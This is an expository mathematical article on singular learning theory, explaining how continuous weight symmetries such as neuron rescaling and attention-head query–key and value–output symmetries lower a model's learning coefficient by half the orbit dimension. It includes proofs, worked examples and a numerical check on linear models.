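# Continuous weight symmetries and the learning coefficient: when each orbit dimension removes one half

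## What is a learning coefficient, and what is a continuous weight symmetry?

The learning coefficient λ measures how complex a statistical model is near its best settings. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight vectors produce the same predictions, including neural networks. For a textbook model with d parameters, λ is d/2. It is usually lower for neural networks, partly because of symmetry. For example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can leave the network's function unchanged. A continuous weight symmetry is a continuous family of such operations, which traces out a curve or surface of equivalent weights. If the surface through a solution has dimension k, the upper bound on λ drops from d/2 to (d − k)/2. λ equals this bound only if a further condition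 holds.

### The volume law

Let the population loss L(w) be the negative log-likelihood of the weights w, averaged over the true data distribution. The excess loss K(w) is L(w) minus its minimum, and a solution is a weight vector with K = 0. In the realisable case, where some weight vector reproduces the true distribution exactly, K equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model.

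Now fix a small tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights with K < ε. This volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, write the law of shrinkage near a solution as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer, the multiplicity. Taking logarithms, λ is the limit of log V(ε) / log ε, which Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reads as a generalised dimension.

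For a single weight with K = w², the condition w² < ε means |w| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. With d weights and K = w₁² + … + w_d², the condition describes a ball of radius ε^(1/2) in d dimensions. Its volume is a constant times ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Positive coefficients in front of the squares turn the ball into an ellipsoid, which changes c but not λ. For K = w⁴, the interval is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. This interval is longer for small ε because w⁴ is flatter than w² near zero. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval has length 0.0002 for w² and 0.02 for w⁴.

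The logarithm appears when equally flat coordinates multiply each other. Lau and colleagues give the example K = w₁²w₂⁴. When both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region K < ε has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The flatter coordinate, w₂, alone determines the exponent. For K = w₁⁴w₂⁴, the area is 4ε^(1/4)(1 + ¼ log(1/ε)). The exponent is still 1/4, but the extra factor of log(1/ε) makes m = 2.

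For a general analytic K the law rests on Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities. The theorem supplies patches of new coordinates u in which K becomes, up to a positive factor, a product of even powers u₁^(2p₁) ⋯ u_d^(2p_d), while the volume element acquires a factor |u₁^(q₁) ⋯ u_d^(q_d)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (q_j + 1)/(2p_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that tie for it. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a neural network with three weights and

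K = (w₁w₂ + w₃)² + w₁²w₂⁴.

Substituting w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₂ and w₃ = u₁u₂(u₂u₃ − 1) gives K = u₁²u₂⁴(1 + u₃²), with volume factor |u₁u₂²|. The exponents of u₁ give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and those of u₂ give (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The remaining patches give no smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half of d/2 = 3/2.

Resolutions of this kind are hard to find for larger models, but two facts often make them unnecessary. First, if two excess losses stay within positive constant multiples of each other near a solution, they have the same λ and m. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) uses this to replace the loss of an attention block with a simpler function. Second, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves λ and m. Lau and colleagues prove this by noting that the Jacobian determinant lies between two positive constants near the solution, so the change can alter c but not the exponent.

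### Why λ replaces half the parameter count

Suppose there are n training samples, with average training loss L_n(w), and a prior density φ over the weights. The free energy is

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. Bayesian model selection prefers the model with the lower free energy. Watanabe's central theorem expands it for large n around a solution w₀:

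F_n = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The two middle terms come from the volume law. Apart from sampling noise, which affects only the remainder, the integral equals exp(−n L_n(w₀)) times the integral of exp(−nK(w)) φ(w). The factor exp(−nK) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is far above 1/n, so the second integral behaves like V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is therefore λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

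The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, has (d/2) log n in this place. Its derivation replaces the loss near the best weights with a quadratic and evaluates a Gaussian integral. Each of the d directions then contributes a width proportional to n^(−1/2), so the product of the widths is proportional to n^(−d/2). This fails if any direction has zero curvature, because the Gaussian formula gives an infinite width for that direction. The true width is of order n^(−1/4) if K grows like w⁴ in that direction, and it never shrinks if K does not depend on the weight at all. These directions add 1/4 and 0 to the coefficient of log n, instead of 1/2. For Watanabe's three-weight network with a million samples, BIC gives a complexity term of about 20.7, but the correct leading term is about 10.4.

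Watanabe's review shows that the expected loss of the Bayesian predictive distribution on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, where λ is the same coefficient. Both results assume an analytic K, a prior that is positive at the solutions, and a log-likelihood ratio whose second moment is at most a constant multiple of K. The last assumption holds if the model can realise the true distribution or is regular for it. Otherwise it can fail, and the free energy may then follow a different law.

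### Global and local coefficients

Watanabe's original coefficient is global, since V(ε) includes near-optimal weights from the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues confine the volume to a small ball around one solution w\* and call the resulting exponent the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (They allow w\* to be a local minimum, with K then measured from L(w\*), and they require that no equally good point in the ball has a smaller coefficient than w\*.)

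The excess loss K = w²(w − 1)⁴ has two solutions, w = 0 and w = 1. Near w = 0, K behaves like w², so the local coefficient is 1/2. Near w = 1, it behaves like (w − 1)⁴, so the local coefficient is 1/4. For small ε, nearly all of the volume where K < ε lies near w = 1, so the global coefficient is 1/4. The global λ is always the minimum of the local ones, and if several solutions tie for the minimum, the global multiplicity is the largest of theirs. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) uses this rule to go from single weight vectors to a whole polynomial network. Estimates for trained networks are local because they use weights sampled around one trained solution.

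Both coefficients depend on the true function as well as the architecture. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x) with w between 0 and 1, whose coefficient is 1/2 if the true function is f₁ and 1/16 if it is f₂.

### Regular, minimally singular and singular

A model is regular at the truth if it has exactly one solution and the Hessian of K there, the matrix of second derivatives, is positive definite. Near that solution, K lies between two constant multiples of a sum of d squares, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Every other case is singular, and some singular cases are much harder to handle than others.

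The mildest singular case is K = w₁² in a model with a second weight w₂ that does not affect K. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region K < ε is a strip of area 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2, although d/2 = 1. Deleting w₂ would leave a regular model with a single weight. The introductory essay *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls such a model minimally singular, meaning that in suitable coordinates K is a sum of squares of some coordinates and does not depend on the others. With s squares, λ = s/2 and m = 1, and the BIC argument holds with s in place of d.

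Other singular losses have no such coordinates. The functions w₁² and w₁² + w₂⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with diagonal entries 2 and 0, but different learning coefficients. Coefficients add when K is a sum of functions of separate weights, so the first has λ = 1/2 and the second has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

| Excess loss near the origin, d = 2 | Rank of the Hessian at the origin | λ | Case |
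|---|---:|---:|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 1 | regular |
| w₁² | 1 | 1/2 | minimally singular |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | singular, no sum of squares |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | singular, no sum of squares |

Half the rank of the Hessian is therefore only a lower bound on λ, though it equals λ in the regular and minimally singular cases. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has a coefficient below d/2 even though its only minimum is the origin, so a coefficient below d/2 does not by itself show that weights are redundant.

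### Orbits of equivalent weights

In the minimally singular example, adding any number to w₂ does not change K, so the equivalent weights form a straight line. In a network, they more often form curves, and group actions describe these curves.

A group is a set of operations that one can compose and undo, with an identity operation that changes nothing. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a functional symmetry as an action of a group on the weights under which the network gives the same output for every input. This is stricter than keeping the loss the same on a particular dataset. A continuous weight symmetry is a functional symmetry whose group is a Lie group, meaning that its elements form a smooth space with a dimension of its own. (Physicists speak of a gauge symmetry.)

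The smallest useful picture is the network f(x) = abx, with one weight a into a hidden unit and one weight b out of it. For any positive number c, the operation

(a, b) → (ca, b/c)

leaves the product ab, and with it the function, unchanged. The group is the positive numbers under multiplication and has dimension one. As Zhao and colleagues explain, the same rescaling acts on each hidden unit of a ReLU network (one whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through), so the picture carries over to networks that people train.

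The orbit of a weight vector is the set of points the group can move it to. The orbit of (2, 3) contains (1, 6), (6, 1) and every other point with positive weights and product 6, which together form one branch of a hyperbola. Points on the other branch, which passes through (−2, −3), compute the same function but form a separate orbit, because a positive c never changes a weight's sign. The orbit of (1, 0) is the positive half of the a-axis, and the orbit of the origin is just the origin.

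The stabiliser of a weight vector is the set of group elements that leave it unchanged. Only c = 1 leaves (2, 3) unchanged, and the same is true of every other point except the origin, which every c leaves unchanged. The dimension k of an orbit is the dimension of the group minus that of the stabiliser, so k = 1 − 0 = 1 away from the origin and k = 1 − 1 = 0 at the origin.

An action is free at a point if only the identity fixes that point. The rescaling action is free everywhere except at the origin. An action is locally free at a point if the stabiliser there is discrete, and this weaker property is enough for the orbit to have the full dimension of the group. For example, let c be any nonzero number, and change the action to (a, b) → (c²a, b/c²). Now c = −1 fixes every point, so the action is free nowhere. Away from the origin, however, the stabiliser contains only 1 and −1, so the action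 is locally free there, and the orbits are the same curves as before.

The quotient is the space in which each orbit counts as a single point. Near (2, 3), the product u = ab is constant along each orbit and differs between orbits, so u identifies the orbit and a second coordinate, such as a, gives the position along it. More generally, near a point where the action is locally free, one can choose d coordinates so that k of them run along the orbits and the other d − k are coordinates on the quotient. This description fails at the origin because the four half-axes are different orbits that all come arbitrarily close to it, and u is zero on all of them.

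Networks also have discrete symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units together with their weights. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) states that permuting attention heads, the parallel blocks inside a transformer layer, creates no flat directions and no continuous orbits. A swap maps a solution to another point with the same local coefficient, so it can multiply c in the volume law but cannot change λ.

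If a continuous symmetry's orbit through a solution has dimension k ≥ 1, then K = 0 along the whole orbit, so the solution is not isolated and the model cannot be regular there. The solution is minimally singular if K has a positive definite Hessian in the d − k coordinates of the quotient. If that Hessian is degenerate, K may contain terms like w⁴, and λ can fall below (d − k)/2.

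## Why does each orbit direction count as one removed parameter?

A symmetry keeps K at zero along a solution's orbit, and also keeps K constant along the orbits of nearby weight vectors that are not solutions. With suitable coordinates, K therefore depends on only d − k of them. The other k contribute nothing to λ, whereas in a regular model each would contribute 1/2.

### The theorem

Let w₀ be a solution in the interior of the parameter space, and suppose that

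- a Lie group of dimension k acts smoothly on the weights near w₀, and the action is locally free at w₀;
- K(g·w) = K(w) for every w near w₀ and every group element g near the identity;
- K is analytic, and the prior density φ is continuous and positive at w₀.

Then there are coordinates (t, z) near w₀, with k entries in t and d − k in z, in which K depends only on z. We write K̄(z) for K as a function of z, which is the excess loss on the quotient. The local λ and m of K at w₀ equal those of K̄ at z = 0, so λ is at most (d − k)/2. If the quotient is regular, λ equals (d − k)/2 and m = 1.

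The upper bound on λ holds even without a symmetry group. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, states that λ is below d/2 whenever the set of solutions has positive dimension, and a short argument bounds the gap. Suppose the solutions include a smooth k-dimensional surface through w₀. Both K and its gradient vanish on that surface, so near w₀, K is at most a constant C times the squared distance to it. Therefore K < ε throughout a tube of radius (ε/C)^(1/2) around the surface. The tube extends this far in d − k directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^((d−k)/2), and λ cannot exceed (d − k)/2.

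However, the tube may be only a small part of the region where K < ε. For example, the excess loss K = w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along the whole w₂-axis, so the tube argument gives λ ≤ 1/2 at the origin, but the true value is 1/4. On nearby lines parallel to that axis, K changes with w₂. By contrast, under a locally free symmetry K is constant along the orbits near w₀, so λ depends only on how K changes across them.

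### Proof: the coordinates

Near the identity, every element of a Lie group has the form exp(X), where X is a generator, or infinitesimal transformation. The generators form a vector space of dimension k. Given a basis X₁, …, X_k, let v_j be the velocity of exp(sX_j)·w₀ at s = 0. For the rescaling (a, b) → (ca, b/c) with c = e^s, the velocity at (a, b) is (a, −b).

The vectors v₁, …, v_k are linearly independent. If they were dependent, some nonzero combination X of the generators would have zero velocity at w₀. Then exp(sX) would fix w₀ for every s, so the stabiliser would contain a curve of group elements. This contradicts local freeness, which requires a discrete stabiliser.

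Now add d − k vectors that complete v₁, …, v_k to a basis of the weight space, and make them the columns of a matrix B. Define

w(t, z) = exp(t₁X₁ + … + t_kX_k) · (w₀ + Bz).

The points w₀ + Bz form a flat slice that crosses the orbit at w₀, and the group element moves each point along its own orbit. At t = 0 and z = 0, the partial derivatives of w are v₁, …, v_k and the columns of B. These form a basis, so by the inverse function theorem (t, z) are valid coordinates near w₀. Invariance gives K(w(t, z)) = K(w₀ + Bz), which does not depend on t. This function, K̄, is analytic even if the action is only smooth, because it is the analytic function K restricted to a flat slice.

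The same fact has a differential form. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Ganev and colleagues, 2022) proves that, at every weight vector, the gradient of an invariant loss is orthogonal to the direction in which each generator moves the weights. For the two-weight rescaling, this means a ∂K/∂a = b ∂K/∂b everywhere, including where the loss is high.

The argument uses local freeness only to make k equal the dimension of the whole group. If the stabiliser of w₀ has positive dimension, the construction still works with a maximal set of generators whose velocities at w₀ are independent, and k is then the dimension of the orbit through w₀. The slice then inherits a symmetry from the stabiliser, so K̄ may be harder to analyse.

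### Proof: the volume and the exponent

Let t range over a small box Q and z over a small box R. Changing from w to (t, z) multiplies the volume element by J(t, z), the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. Both J and the prior density φ are continuous and positive at w₀, so on small enough boxes their product lies between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The prior-weighted volume of the region K < ε is the integral of φJ over all t in Q and all z in R with K̄(z) < ε. The condition does not involve t, so Fubini's theorem separates the two integrations and gives

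c₁ |Q| V̄(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ c₂ |Q| V̄(ε),

where |Q| is the volume of Q and V̄(ε) is the volume of the region K̄ < ε in R. The orbit factor |Q| does not depend on ε. V and V̄ therefore stay within constant multiples of each other as ε shrinks, which forces the same power of ε and the same power of the logarithm. This proves that λ and m agree.

*Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) handles the change of coordinates with integrals instead of volumes. It uses the fact that the integral of K^(−s) near a solution converges when s < λ and diverges when s ≥ λ. The argument still works if the bound on the Jacobian fails on a set of measure zero, because such a set does not affect the integral.

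The minimum of K̄ is zero, at z = 0, so K̄(z) is at most a constant times |z|² near that point. The region K̄ < ε then contains a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/2) in d − k dimensions, so the exponent of K̄ satisfies λ ≤ (d − k)/2.

If the quotient is regular, K̄ has a positive definite Hessian H at z = 0. For large n, substituting z = y/√n turns the integral over z into a Gaussian one, and

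∫∫ exp(−nK̄(z)) φJ dz dt ≈ (2π/n)^((d−k)/2) (det H)^(−1/2) ∫ φJ(t, 0) dt.

Integrating over each of the d − k z-coordinates gives a factor n^(−1/2), while integrating over the t-coordinates gives no power of n. The negative logarithm of the integral is therefore ((d − k)/2) log n plus a constant, with no log log n term, so λ = (d − k)/2 and m = 1. A locally free action does not guarantee a regular quotient, and when H is degenerate, λ is strictly smaller than (d − k)/2.

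An orbit direction is the extreme case of a flat direction. When K is a sum of functions of separate coordinates, a coordinate u along which K grows like u^(2p) adds 1/(2p) to λ. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), a paper on training methods that respect symmetries, treats a continuous symmetry as the limit of infinite p, where this contribution tends to zero.

That paper assumes a free and proper action. Properness prevents an orbit from returning arbitrarily close to itself after a long detour, and properness and freeness together make the whole quotient a smooth manifold of dimension d − k. The local theorem needs neither condition. If an orbit passes through the box again at another value of z, K̄ has the same value at both places. When H is positive definite and the box is small, K̄ is zero only at z = 0, so a regular quotient also rules out returns that accumulate at w₀.

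### Two weights and a non-zero target

Take the network f(x) = abx with standard normal inputs x, and let the true output be x plus Gaussian noise of variance one. Then

K = ½(ab − 1)².

The solutions form the hyperbola ab = 1. The origin is not on this curve, so the rescaling action is free at every solution. Here d = 2 and k = 1.

The branch with positive weights has coordinates u = ab and t = log a. Then a = e^t and b = ue^(−t), and rescaling by c adds log c to t and leaves u fixed. The Jacobian determinant is e^t · e^(−t) = 1, so areas in the (t, u) plane equal areas in the (a, b) plane. The excess loss is ½(u − 1)², which has second derivative 1 at u = 1, so the quotient is regular and the theorem gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

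The volume confirms this. The condition K < ε means that u differs from 1 by less than (2ε)^(1/2). With a between 1 and 2, t runs from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the area is

V(ε) = 0.693 × 2(2ε)^(1/2).

The area is 0.139 at ε = 0.005 and 0.0139 at ε = 0.00005. The area shrinks tenfold when ε shrinks a hundredfold, so 100^(−λ) = 1/10 and λ = 1/2. In a regular model with two weights, the area would shrink a hundredfold for the same change in ε.

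The strip does not look uniform in the original weights. At a given a, the permitted interval of b has length 2(2ε)^(1/2)/a, so the strip is half as wide at a = 2 as at a = 1. The width varies along the orbit, but at every point it shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2), and the exponent depends only on that rate. (A target of zero is a different case, because the origin is then a solution and the action is not free there.)

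### The same count for polynomial networks

Graziani proves a version of the theorem for polynomial networks, whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power r. His companion paper, *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026), describes their symmetry group. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by c multiplies its output by c^r, so dividing its outgoing weights by c^r restores the network's original function. Each hidden unit of a fully connected network has one such rescaling. Permutations of the units within a layer complete the group but do not increase its dimension.

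Graziani considers weight vectors with no inactive or redundant hidden units, on which this group acts freely. Near such a point, his Lemma 2.3 gives analytic coordinates in which the network's function, not just K, is independent of the symmetry directions. He obtains these coordinates from the algebraic quotient map and the submersion theorem, whereas the proof above builds them from generators. Both proofs then absorb the Jacobian and prior into a factor bounded between two positive constants, and use Fubini's theorem to integrate out the orbit coordinates.

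His Theorem 2.1 instead uses the derivative of the map from weights to functions. If this derivative has its maximal rank at every solution in the parameter domain, and at least one solution is in the interior, λ is half that rank and m = 1. The constant rank theorem gives coordinates in which the map keeps some and discards the rest, so K lies between two multiples of a sum of squares. This argument doesn't use a group, and it discards every direction in which the function stays constant, whether or not a known symmetry explains it. The symmetry argument discards only orbit directions, but it reduces the problem to d − k coordinates even where the rank drops and the constant rank theorem doesn't apply.

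The two results agree when the rank equals d − k, which means the function is constant to first order only along the orbit directions. (Graziani's own d already has the group dimension subtracted.) Graziani proves that this holds for every architecture in some families. One example is a network with three inputs, three hidden units, three outputs and r = 3, which has 18 weights and three rescalings. Its learning coefficient is (18 − 3)/2 = 7.5, compared with 9 for a regular model of the same size. This value applies to every target that has a solution inside the domain and is not a limit of functions from networks with an inactive or redundant unit.

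### What "lowers" compares

A symmetry lowers λ by k/2 relative to a regular model with the same number of parameters as the network. Removing the symmetry from the network does not raise λ.

The model f(x) = bx has one weight and λ = 1/2. Writing its coefficient as ab adds a second weight and a symmetry. Half the parameter count rises from 1/2 to 1, but λ stays at 1/2. The second weight doesn't change the model's complexity, since for any non-zero target it only adds ways to write the same function.

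Gauge fixing reverses this step by keeping one weight vector from each orbit. Setting a = 1 gives K = ½(b − 1)², a regular model with one weight. Setting a = b, with both positive, gives K = ½(a² − 1)², which is close to 2(a − 1)² near the solution. The second derivatives at the solution are 1 and 4, so the constants in the volume law differ, but λ = 1/2 in both cases. Any smooth slice of dimension d − k that crosses the orbit at a non-zero angle can replace the flat slice in the proof. The excess loss on such a slice differs from K̄ only by a smooth change of coordinates, so the gauge-fixed model with d − k parameters has the same λ and m as the full model.

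However, the slice must cross the orbit, not just touch it. The line a + b = 2 is tangent to the hyperbola ab = 1 at (1, 1). On this line a = 1 + s and b = 1 − s, so K = ½s⁴ and the exponent is 1/4. The line is not a valid gauge because it meets each orbit with ab slightly below 1 at two points and misses every orbit with ab above 1.

Some methods favour one point on each orbit without enforcing that choice. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) does this by adding a norm-balancing term for networks with rescaling symmetry. The term does not restrict the functions the network can compute. In a small regression experiment, a weak term left performance essentially unchanged, while a strong one could increase validation error.

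Whether such a term changes λ depends on how it scales with the number of samples, n. Adding μ(a² − b²)² to the loss per sample, with μ > 0, makes (1, 1) an isolated minimum with a positive definite Hessian and raises λ from 1/2 to 1. If the same penalty is in the prior instead, it does not grow with n, so the prior density stays positive along the hyperbola and λ remains 1/2.

### Orbit volume and the constant term

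The orbit still affects the free energy through the factor ∫ φJ(t, 0) dt in the Gaussian formula. This factor is the length, area or volume of the orbit, weighted by the prior. The factor's negative logarithm belongs to the part of the free energy that stays bounded as n grows.

In the two-weight network with a constant prior density of 1, the factor is log 2 ≈ 0.69 if a lies between 1 and 2. It is 2 log 10 ≈ 4.6 if a lies between 1/10 and 10, and 2 log 1000 ≈ 13.8 if a lies between 1/1000 and 1000. Widening the range from [1/10, 10] to [1/1000, 1000] triples the volume at every small ε and lowers the free energy by log 3 ≈ 1.1, whatever the sample size. With no limits on a, the factor is infinite, so the integral diverges for every n and the free energy is undefined.

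One of the two common remedies is a proper prior, whose total mass is one. If a and b have independent standard normal priors, the factor over both branches of the hyperbola ab = 1 is about 0.134, which is also the prior density of the product ab at 1. In general, integrating the prior along the orbits gives the density it induces on the quotient. A gauge-fixed model with this induced prior therefore has the same λ as the full model and exactly the same free energy at every n.

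Graziani adopts the other remedy, a compact parameter domain. The rescaling orbits of a polynomial network are unbounded, so they always reach the boundary of such a domain. He therefore requires the rank condition at boundary solutions too, since λ could otherwise depend on the shape of the boundary. Lau and colleagues also assume a compact parameter space, but their local coefficient involves only the part of the orbit inside a small ball.

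The prior must also be positive at the solutions, which rules out Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's predictions change with the weights. Predictions do not change along an orbit, so the determinant and the prior are both zero wherever the orbits have positive dimension. *Dead Directions* (2026) measures volumes with the Fisher matrix, so it first divides out exact symmetry directions to avoid this problem.

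The constant also absorbs finite symmetry groups, because they only multiply the integral by a fixed number, as *Symmetries and Singularities* notes. The two branches of the hyperbola contribute a factor of 2, which lowers the free energy by 0.69. A layer of ten distinguishable hidden units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, which lower the free energy by about 15.1. One orbit direction saves ½ log n relative to a regular model, which is 6.9 at a million samples. The permutations have the larger effect at that sample size, but their contribution stays at 15.1 as n grows.

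### A numerical check with exact evidence

For most networks nobody can compute the free energy exactly. Linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior is an exception, and Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, used it to test the coefficient of log n. The model is

y = xᵀBθ + noise,

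where θ contains d trainable weights and B is a fixed matrix. Adding to θ any vector that B sends to zero leaves every prediction unchanged. These translations form a group of dimension k = d − rank(B), and they act freely. The quotient is regular because the loss is a positive definite quadratic in Bθ. The theorem therefore gives λ = (d − k)/2, or half the rank of B.

The free energy is the negative logarithm of the evidence, and its exact formula includes the complexity term ½ log det(I + αS). Here α is the ratio of prior variance to noise variance, and S is the d × d matrix of inner products between the columns of the data matrix after multiplication by B. As n grows, rank(B) eigenvalues of S grow in proportion to n, and each adds ½ log n. The other k eigenvalues, one for each orbit direction, are zero, so each adds ½ log 1 = 0.

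Rao set d = 6, varied the rank of B from 1 to 6, and drew standard normal inputs at sample sizes of 50, 100, 200, 400 and larger, with several random seeds. At each sample size he subtracted the exact log evidence from the BIC approximation, which has a penalty of (d/2) log n, and he fitted a line to the difference against log n. BIC's penalty is too large by (k/2) log n, so the expected slope is −k/2. He then repeated the fit with λ in place of d/2, for which the expected slope is zero.

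| Rank of B | Orbit dimension k | Expected BIC slope | Measured BIC slope | Measured slope with λ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Each additional orbit dimension changes the BIC slope by about one half, and no measured slope is more than 0.07 from its expected value. The two approximations differ by exactly (k/2) log n, so the last two columns are not independent evidence. The figures come from one representative configuration and have no error bars. A separate fit for a regular model gave a slope of 0.20 instead of the theoretical value of zero, so errors that large can occur at these sample sizes.

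Two formulas in the paper need correction. Proposition 3 gives the BIC slope as +k/2, although the paper's definition of the error and its measurements both imply −k/2. Rao also proposes estimating λ by fitting the log evidence against log n and multiplying the slope by −½. The log evidence contains the term −nL_n(w₀), which grows linearly in n, so one must remove that term before the fit. The remaining slope is −λ, so the correct multiplier is −1.

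A second experiment compared two ways of writing the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. The exact log evidences were −297.53 and −297.76, a difference of 0.23. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, an extra penalty of 7.95 for the redundant six-column version. With λ in place of d/2, both versions scored −293.80. This comparison is weaker support than the regression test because the paper's formula for it gives each observation its own coefficients. The evidence is then a product of n independent factors, with no log n term to check.

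## How large is the reduction for an attention head and for a whole transformer?

An attention head has a much larger continuous symmetry than the rescaling of the two-weight network. The head takes a sequence of token vectors, each of width E, and computes how much each token's output draws on every other token. It uses a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, both of size E × h, where h is the head width. The score between tokens x_i and x_j is

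x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j,

multiplied by a fixed factor of 1/√h. The softmax function then turns the scores of each token i into positive attention weights that sum to one.

### The query–key symmetry

Let g be any invertible h × h matrix, and replace (W_Q, W_K) with (W_Q g, W_K g^−T), where g^−T is the transpose of the inverse of g. The new product is

W_Q g (W_K g^−T)ᵀ = W_Q g g⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

so every score stays the same for every input. The invertible h × h matrices form the general linear group GL(h), which has dimension h².

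If W_Q has full column rank, W_Q g = W_Q only when g is the identity, so the action is free and the orbit has dimension h². If W_K also has full column rank, the product W_Q W_Kᵀ has rank h, and the quotient near this point is the space of E × E matrices of rank h. Such a matrix has h linearly independent columns, which take Eh numbers to specify. Each of the other E − h columns is a linear combination of these, specified by h coefficients. The dimension of the quotient is therefore Eh + h(E − h) = 2Eh − h², the number of weights minus the orbit dimension.

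### The exact coefficient for one head

Theorem 1 of *Symmetries and Singularities* states that, when both matrices have full column rank,

λ = (2Eh − h²)/2 and m = 1.

The theorem covers a narrow setting. The model is a graph transformer that predicts which node of a graph a given node attends to, so the attention weights are the output distribution. Only W_Q and W_K are trained. A teacher of the same form generates the labels, so the true distribution is realisable.

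The theorem also assumes that every change to the product W_Q W_Kᵀ changes the output distribution. A small change ΔC in this product changes the score between tokens i and j by x_iᵀ ΔC x_j/√h. Adding a constant to all of a token's scores doesn't change the softmax output, so only the variation of the score change over j matters. The theorem requires the variance of the score change, with j drawn from the teacher's attention weights and averaged over inputs, to be at least a positive constant times the sum of the squared entries of ΔC. Under mild conditions on the inputs and the teacher, K then lies between two constant multiples of that sum.

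It remains to find the weight changes that leave the product fixed to first order. They satisfy

ΔW_Q W_Kᵀ + W_Q ΔW_Kᵀ = 0.

Multiplying on the right by W_K(W_KᵀW_K)⁻¹ gives ΔW_Q = W_Q X for some h × h matrix X. Substituting this back gives ΔW_K = −W_K Xᵀ, because W_Q has full column rank. These changes are exactly the orbit directions, one for each of the h² entries of X. K grows quadratically in the other 2Eh − h² directions, so the quotient is regular.

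For E = 4 and h = 2, the head has sixteen parameters. Let W_Q and W_K both have the 2 × 2 identity in their top two rows and zeros below. Change the top and bottom halves of W_Q by A₁ and A₂, and those of W_K by B₁ and B₂. To first order, the four 2 × 2 blocks of the product change as follows:

| Block of the product | First-order change |
|---|---|
| top left | A₁ + B₁ᵀ |
| top right | B₂ᵀ |
| bottom left | A₂ |
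| bottom right | 0 |

K is constant along the four orbit directions, which have A₂ = B₂ = 0 and A₁ = −B₁ᵀ. It therefore behaves like a sum of twelve squares, and λ = 6 instead of d/2 = 8.

*Symmetries and Singularities* states that the visibility assumption depends on the inputs and needs to be checked. The assumption fails under layer normalisation, which GPT-2 and many other transformers apply before attention. The normalised token vector has entries γ_i x̂_i + β_i, where the x̂_i sum to zero and the γ_i and β_i are trained parameters. If every γ_i is non-zero, the vector u with entries 1/γ_i has the same inner product with every token vector, equal to the sum of β_i/γ_i. Adding ubᵀ to W_K, for any vector b of length h, therefore adds the same constant to all of a token's scores and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

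These shifts add h dimensions to the orbit, so λ is at most (2Eh − h² − h)/2. In the small example the bound is 5, and λ equals 5 if no other weight changes leave the output unchanged.

### The value–output symmetry

Each head also has a value matrix W_V of size E × h and an output matrix W_O of size h × E. The head averages the token vectors using the attention weights and multiplies the result by W_V W_O. Replacing (W_V, W_O) with (W_V g, g⁻¹W_O) leaves this product unchanged for any invertible g. This g can be chosen independently of the one used for the queries and keys, so the full group for one head is GL(h) × GL(h), with dimension 2h².

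An attention layer on its own usually has no other symmetries except permutations of its heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem to this effect. Suppose two layers compute the same function on all token sequences, their W_O matrices have full row rank, their other matrices have full column rank, and no two heads within a layer have the same query–key product. Then a permutation of heads and one element of GL(h) × GL(h) per head turn one layer into the other. The theorem doesn't exclude the shifts of W_K above, because a layer that follows layer normalisation receives only some of the possible inputs.

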